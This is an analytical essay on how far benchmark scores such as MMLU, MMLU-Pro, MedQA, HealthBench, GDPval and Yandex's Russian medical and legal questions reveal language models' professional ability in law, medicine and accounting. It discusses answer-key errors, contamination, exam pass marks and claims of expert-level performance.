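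Robinson and colleagues had made a different argument against memorisation in 2022. They reasoned that if Codex had memorised the answers, it should have recognised them under either method of asking, but it did far worse when it rated each answer separately. Shuffling the options did not systematically hurt it either. The shuffling result is more convincing, because a model that had seen the questions with their lettered options might not recognise the answers when rating them separately. They also argued that Codex carried no more risk of memorisation than GPT-3 because its extra training had used only Python files. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 25 points on MMLU, which suggests that the Codex they used had learned from more than code.

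This doesn't rule out contamination in newer models, and at least one developer has very likely collected some of the questions and answers by accident. But the pattern in the faulty law questions is only weak evidence of contamination.

### Law in MMLU-Pro

The best models now score above 90% overall on the original test, so it can no longer separate them. Sun repeated the questions on which DeepSeek-v3.2's answers had been uncertain, and its MMLU score rose only from 91.13% to 91.18%. Researchers have largely moved to harder tests such as MMLU-Pro, a 2024 successor that keeps some of the original questions, adds others and offers up to ten options. Scores on its 1,101 law questions are not comparable with scores on MMLU's, since a random guess among ten options is right only 10% of the time.

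The 2024 models did poorly on them even when they wrote out their reasoning. Claude 3 Opus scored 53.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 51.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.8%, according to the test creators' results, which Sun reprints. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 66.3% in Sun's experiment. That was the lowest of its 14 subject scores, eight points below history and 26 below mathematics.

DeepSeek-v3.2 reached that score only on a second attempt. Sun's method checks how the model spreads its probability over the options and, if no option stands out, shows the model its previous answer and prompts it to start again. This happened on 98% of the law questions. The score after the first attempt was only 16.3%, which is hard to believe as a measure of legal knowledge, since Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model from 2024, had scored 39.9%. A fault in how the first answers were prompted or recorded seems more likely, so the 50-point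 rise should not count as a gain from reconsidering.

The 66.3% is a more reasonable figure, but it probably also understates what current models can do, because developers have since released stronger ones. Flaws in the questions may also explain some of the models' weakness in law. Gema and colleagues note that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, and its longer list of options leaves more room for a second defensible answer.

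## What the scores were said to show about professional work

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) wrote in *Language modelling at scale* that the model showed "a significant advancement towards human expert performance" on MMLU. Its overall score of 60.0% closed a little over a quarter of the gap between UnifiedQA's 48.9% and the 89.8% estimated for experts. The claim was fair as a statement about progress on one test.

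Rae and colleagues also hoped that language models would come to "provide expert advice", but the MMLU score is much weaker evidence of that ability. They listed "the confident propagation of incorrect information" among Gopher's failings. In one conversation, Gopher gave wrong answers about a tennis champion, the French-speaking territories of South America and a famous equation, and denied being unsure of any of them. MMLU's scoring does not take a model's confidence into account, although a client may act on a confident mistake.

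### Legal knowledge as a route to alignment

John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, attached far more importance to models' progress in law. In *Law Informs Code* (2023), first circulated in September 2022, he argued that law could help align AI with human values. Nobody can specify in advance how an AI system should act in every situation. Legislators and the parties to a contract have the same problem, and legal systems have ways of coping with it, such as broad standards that courts apply to cases nobody foresaw. A fiduciary duty, for instance, obliges an adviser to act in the client's interest without listing every permitted act. Nay also considered law the most democratic record available of what a society values, so a model that understood it would have a better idea of what people want.

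He proposed that developers show that a system understands the law before letting it act on its own, with a higher bar for more capable systems. He compared this to certifying financial advisers, but said that running millions of simulated cases on a model costs far less than examining people. His suggested tests included bar exam scores and contract analysis, and he cited MMLU's professional law subject as one on which models still did worse than experts.

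The MMLU law scores measured only a small part of the legal knowledge relevant to Nay's argument. They showed models getting better at applying rules of property, contract and evidence to invented facts, but his argument depends more on open-ended standards, which he tested separately. Nay (2023) found that a GPT-3 model from 2020 answered 27% of questions about fiduciary obligations correctly, worse than random guessing, while OpenAI's two latest models at the time scored 73% and 78%. This is decent evidence that models' knowledge of legal standards was growing quickly.

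Critics of the proposal replied that any very capable system would understand the law, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Nay's best answer is that people could use the legal system to assess an AI more intelligent than themselves, because courts already settle disputes whose technical details judges do not understand. No institution has the authority to settle ethical disputes, so this is a reason to prefer law to ethics as a standard, but it doesn't show how to make a system care about the law. Nay was also wary of benchmarks, because many contain errors and developers may optimize for the test at the expense of real understanding.

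### Google's claims about medicine and human experts

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (December 2022), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues assembled seven sets of medical questions to test Google's models. One set consisted of the six MMLU subjects they considered "most relevant to medical knowledge": professional medicine, clinical knowledge, college medicine, anatomy, medical genetics and college biology. Only a quarter of its test questions (272 of 1,089) are USMLE samples, so an average over the six subjects mostly reflects knowledge from textbooks and undergraduate courses.

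Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) report in the journal version that Flan-PaLM scored 83.8% on professional medicine. That is close to the 87% that MMLU's creators cited for a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile, so a reader might have inferred that the model was nearly as good as an outstanding young doctor.

The same researchers then tested something closer to giving advice. A panel of clinicians wrote answers to 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. Flan-PaLM also answered them, as did Med-PaLM, a version of it that the researchers had lightly tuned on a few examples selected with clinicians' help. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and five people without medical training judged how helpful the answers were.

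| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| With incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Missing important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Helpful, according to lay readers | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Flan-PaLM's answers were much worse than its exam score would suggest. The light tuning that produced Med-PaLM raised agreement with the consensus by 31 points, probably without teaching the model much new medicine. Flan-PaLM apparently already had most of the knowledge but was bad at putting it into an answer. The exam score was therefore a better guide to what the model could do after tuning than to what it did before. Med-PaLM's answers still contained incorrect or inappropriate material 13 times as often as the clinicians'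 did, perhaps because they were longer than Flan-PaLM's. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences in the table mean little.

Google's researchers wrote that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians" and that multiple-choice exam questions are easier than clinical work. Experts write the case descriptions for these questions and usually choose cases with a preferred answer, while a clinician has to get the information from the patient and turn it into a plan.

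A year later Google went further, claiming in *Gemini* (2023), the report on its next family of models, that Gemini Ultra "surpasses human-expert performance on the exam benchmark MMLU". The claim was limited to that one benchmark and relied on the higher of the model's two scores, 90.04%, which was about a quarter of a point, or 34 questions, above the expert estimate. The sampling margin for a score near 90% on a test of MMLU's size is about half a point, and the expert estimate was partly guesswork, so the result cannot show that the model was better than experts.

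### MMLU in a definition of general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus uses MMLU to help define general AI in a question asking when the first such system will appear. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against skeptical judges, assemble a model car from instructions, solve programming problems and show competence in diverse fields of expertise, as measured by MMLU. An earlier wording required at least 75% accuracy in every MMLU subject and an average of 90%. The 75% condition has since been removed, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy from February 2026, has only the 90% average.

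Faulty answer keys could have prevented the earlier condition from being met in virology. Gema and colleagues found the wrong answer marked as correct in 33 of the 100 virology questions they checked, so a perfect virologist could score at most 67% on that sample. The full subject has 166 questions, and a score of 75% requires matching the key on 125, which allows 41 misses. Given the 33 known wrong keys, a perfect virologist could reach 75% only if the other 66 questions had no more than eight. The audit's error rate suggests they have about 22.

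A system that had memorized the answer key from its training data could still have met the condition, while a system that knew virology perfectly would have failed it.

The current MMLU condition in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is no longer much of an obstacle. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 91.1% overall, though its average might differ slightly if every subject were weighted equally. In early December 2026, forecasters still estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in April 2030, so they evidently expect the other conditions to take longer.

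### Would Gopher have passed the medical exam?

USMLE's guidance is that candidates typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass. Gopher scored 64.0% on MMLU's professional medicine questions (174 out of 272), but that alone does not show that an AI had reached the standard for a US medical license by December 2021.

Gopher's 64% on MMLU's professional medicine questions is too close to the 60% pass mark to show that it would pass the exam. With 272 questions, the score has a margin of error of 5.7 points either way. MMLU's four-option format also makes the questions easier. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on the four-option version of MedQA, a larger set of USMLE-style questions, but 62.0% on the five-option version. The same 5.6-point drop would put Gopher at 58.4%.

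The choice of practice questions affects the score even more. Flan-PaLM scored 16 points higher on MMLU's professional medicine questions than on the four-option version of MedQA, although both sets are modelled on the same exam. A model could therefore reach the pass mark on only one of them.

The actual USMLE also consists of three exams, called Steps, and a candidate must pass each one. Some questions include images, which Gopher could not read. Step 3 has computer simulations in which the candidate orders tests and treatments as a case develops. The examiners adjust for the difficulty of each version, so 60% is only a rough guide to the passing mark. Chinchilla's 75.4%, three months after Gopher, is stronger evidence, because it would still be above 60% after losing 5.6 points for a fifth answer option and another five for bad luck. Chinchilla probably met a passing standard on written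 sample questions, but this does not show that it could have passed the full exam.

Law has no equivalent official percentage. The bar examiners convert the number of correct answers to a scaled score, most states combine that score with written work, and each state sets its own pass mark. The CPA exam's pass mark of 75 is also a scaled score. The nearest comparison for law is the average candidate's score, about 68% of the multistate questions right, according to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. Gopher's 44.5% and Chinchilla's 56.5% were clearly below that, even allowing for the different questions.

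### How whole exams replaced the subsets

Researchers soon had less need to compare MMLU scores with professional exam results, because they began testing models on practice exams and sample questions. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 answered about half the questions correctly on a full multistate practice exam. The same month, another team tested ChatGPT on publicly released questions from all three USMLE Steps and found that it scored at or near the pass mark. In accounting, Bommarito and colleagues reported in *GPT-3 as Knowledge Worker* (2023) that a GPT-3.5 model got only 14.4% on a sample CPA section with many calculations but 57.6% on a broader set of multiple-choice questions, a difference that a single accounting score would have hidden.

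GPT-4 passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam in March 2023, including the essays and the drafting tasks. OpenAI put its score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez later estimated that the score was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and lower on the written parts. MMLU has no written part, so it could not have measured that weakness.

In medicine, developers also used MedQA. The best scores on it rose from around 50% for a specialized biomedical model in December 2022 to 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 in June 2023, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Google said Med-PaLM 2 answered exam questions at an "expert doctor level", a phrase that *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* repeats. Like the Gemini claim, this compares a model with people on exam questions and is easy to misread as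 a comparison of professional work.

### What an exam leaves out

The main objection to all these claims is that exam questions test knowledge, while much professional work comes before and after applying it. The MMLU question about the hermit states that an explosive charge injured the salesman. A real lawyer might first have to find out who buried it, from a client with good reason not to say. Krete's accountant would have to ask whether wages were her only income. Someone then has to draft the claim or the tax return, explain it to the client, and answer for any mistakes. Lawyers can lose their licenses over mistakes, a penalty that doesn't apply to a model.

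Defenders of exams can reply that licensing bodies use the same kind of questions to decide who may practice. If a few hundred multiple-choice questions help protect the public from incompetent doctors, it seems odd to dismiss them when a model answers them correctly.

Licensing bodies do not rely on exams alone. Doctors also need a medical degree and supervised training in a hospital, and accountants usually need a year of supervised work. Until 2020, the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) included a day when candidates examined actors playing patients. The organizers then dropped it and left medical schools to judge clinical skills.

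The exams also work for people partly because someone with one of the abilities a profession needs tends to have the others. Someone who can answer 200 bar questions has usually spent three years reading cases and writing about them, and can hold a conversation and notice when a client is evasive, so the exam does not need to test all of that. A language model can acquire the exam knowledge without the other abilities, as Flan-PaLM's answers to questions from the public suggest.

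The defenders have a stronger case about low scores. A system that misapplies a rule when the question supplies every fact is unlikely to apply it correctly when it has to find the facts itself. GPT-3's 34.5% on law was therefore good evidence that it was not ready for legal work, whereas a score of 90% would not have settled whether it was ready.

### Direct measures of professional tasks

Since 2025, researchers have tested models on tasks closer to what professionals do. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 realistic health conversations, mostly with patients or clinicians. Doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as advising emergency care or asking for a missing detail, and a model grades the reply against them. The project involved 262 doctors. GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's later model o3 scored 60%. GPT-4o had scored 88.0% on MMLU, so it had far more room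 for improvement than the exam result suggested. But the two percentages can't be compared as grades, because few replies could meet every HealthBench criterion, and doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the leading models.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses, but not doctors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

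GPT-4o scored less than two points below the expert estimate on MMLU but fell far short of experts on GDPval's tasks. Newer models have generally done better on both, so exam scores do provide some information about professional ability. But MMLU scores had little room left to rise just as performance on GDPval began to improve quickly. GDPval is also easier for models than most jobs, because it provides the instructions and documents at the start and doesn't require them to question a client.

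A Russian test gives a more direct comparison with exam scores. Yandex, the company behind the Alice AI assistant, described it in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model. The developers had several models answer users' anonymized medical and legal queries. Experts looked for mistakes in the answers and wrote questions to expose them, each with a clear correct answer. A second expert answered every question independently, and a third settled disagreements. This review changed about 20% of the original questions or answers. Auditors found a similar share of faulty questions in MMLU's law subject, 18 in 100, which suggests that such errors are normal in professional questions until someone checks them.

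The table compares six models' scores on these questions with their scores on MMLU-Pro. All six are base models, which have not had the final training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, all subjects | Yandex medicine | Yandex law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 69.9% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| Alice AI LLM 235B | 68.2% | 59.9% | 46.5% |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 66.8% | 63.6% | 49.6% |
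| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.5% | 60.7% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63.2% | 59.0% | 27.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.4% | 50.6% | 22.5% |

Of the six models, Nvidia's Nemotron had the best MMLU-Pro score but came last on the Yandex medicine questions and second to last on the law questions. The rank correlation between MMLU-Pro and the Yandex questions is about zero (−0.03) for medicine and 0.37 for law. Without Nemotron, these rise to 0.7 and 0.9, so one model accounts for most of the mismatch, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

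Language is an obvious alternative explanation, because MMLU-Pro is in English and the Yandex questions are in Russian. Yandex also trained its own two models with Russian users in mind, and those users presumably ask mostly about Russian law, so the law results are weak evidence of general legal skill. Language probably doesn't fully explain the medical results, because Nemotron nearly matched Qwen on a Russian test based on school-leaving exams (84.3% against 84.7%) but scored 17 points lower on the medical questions.
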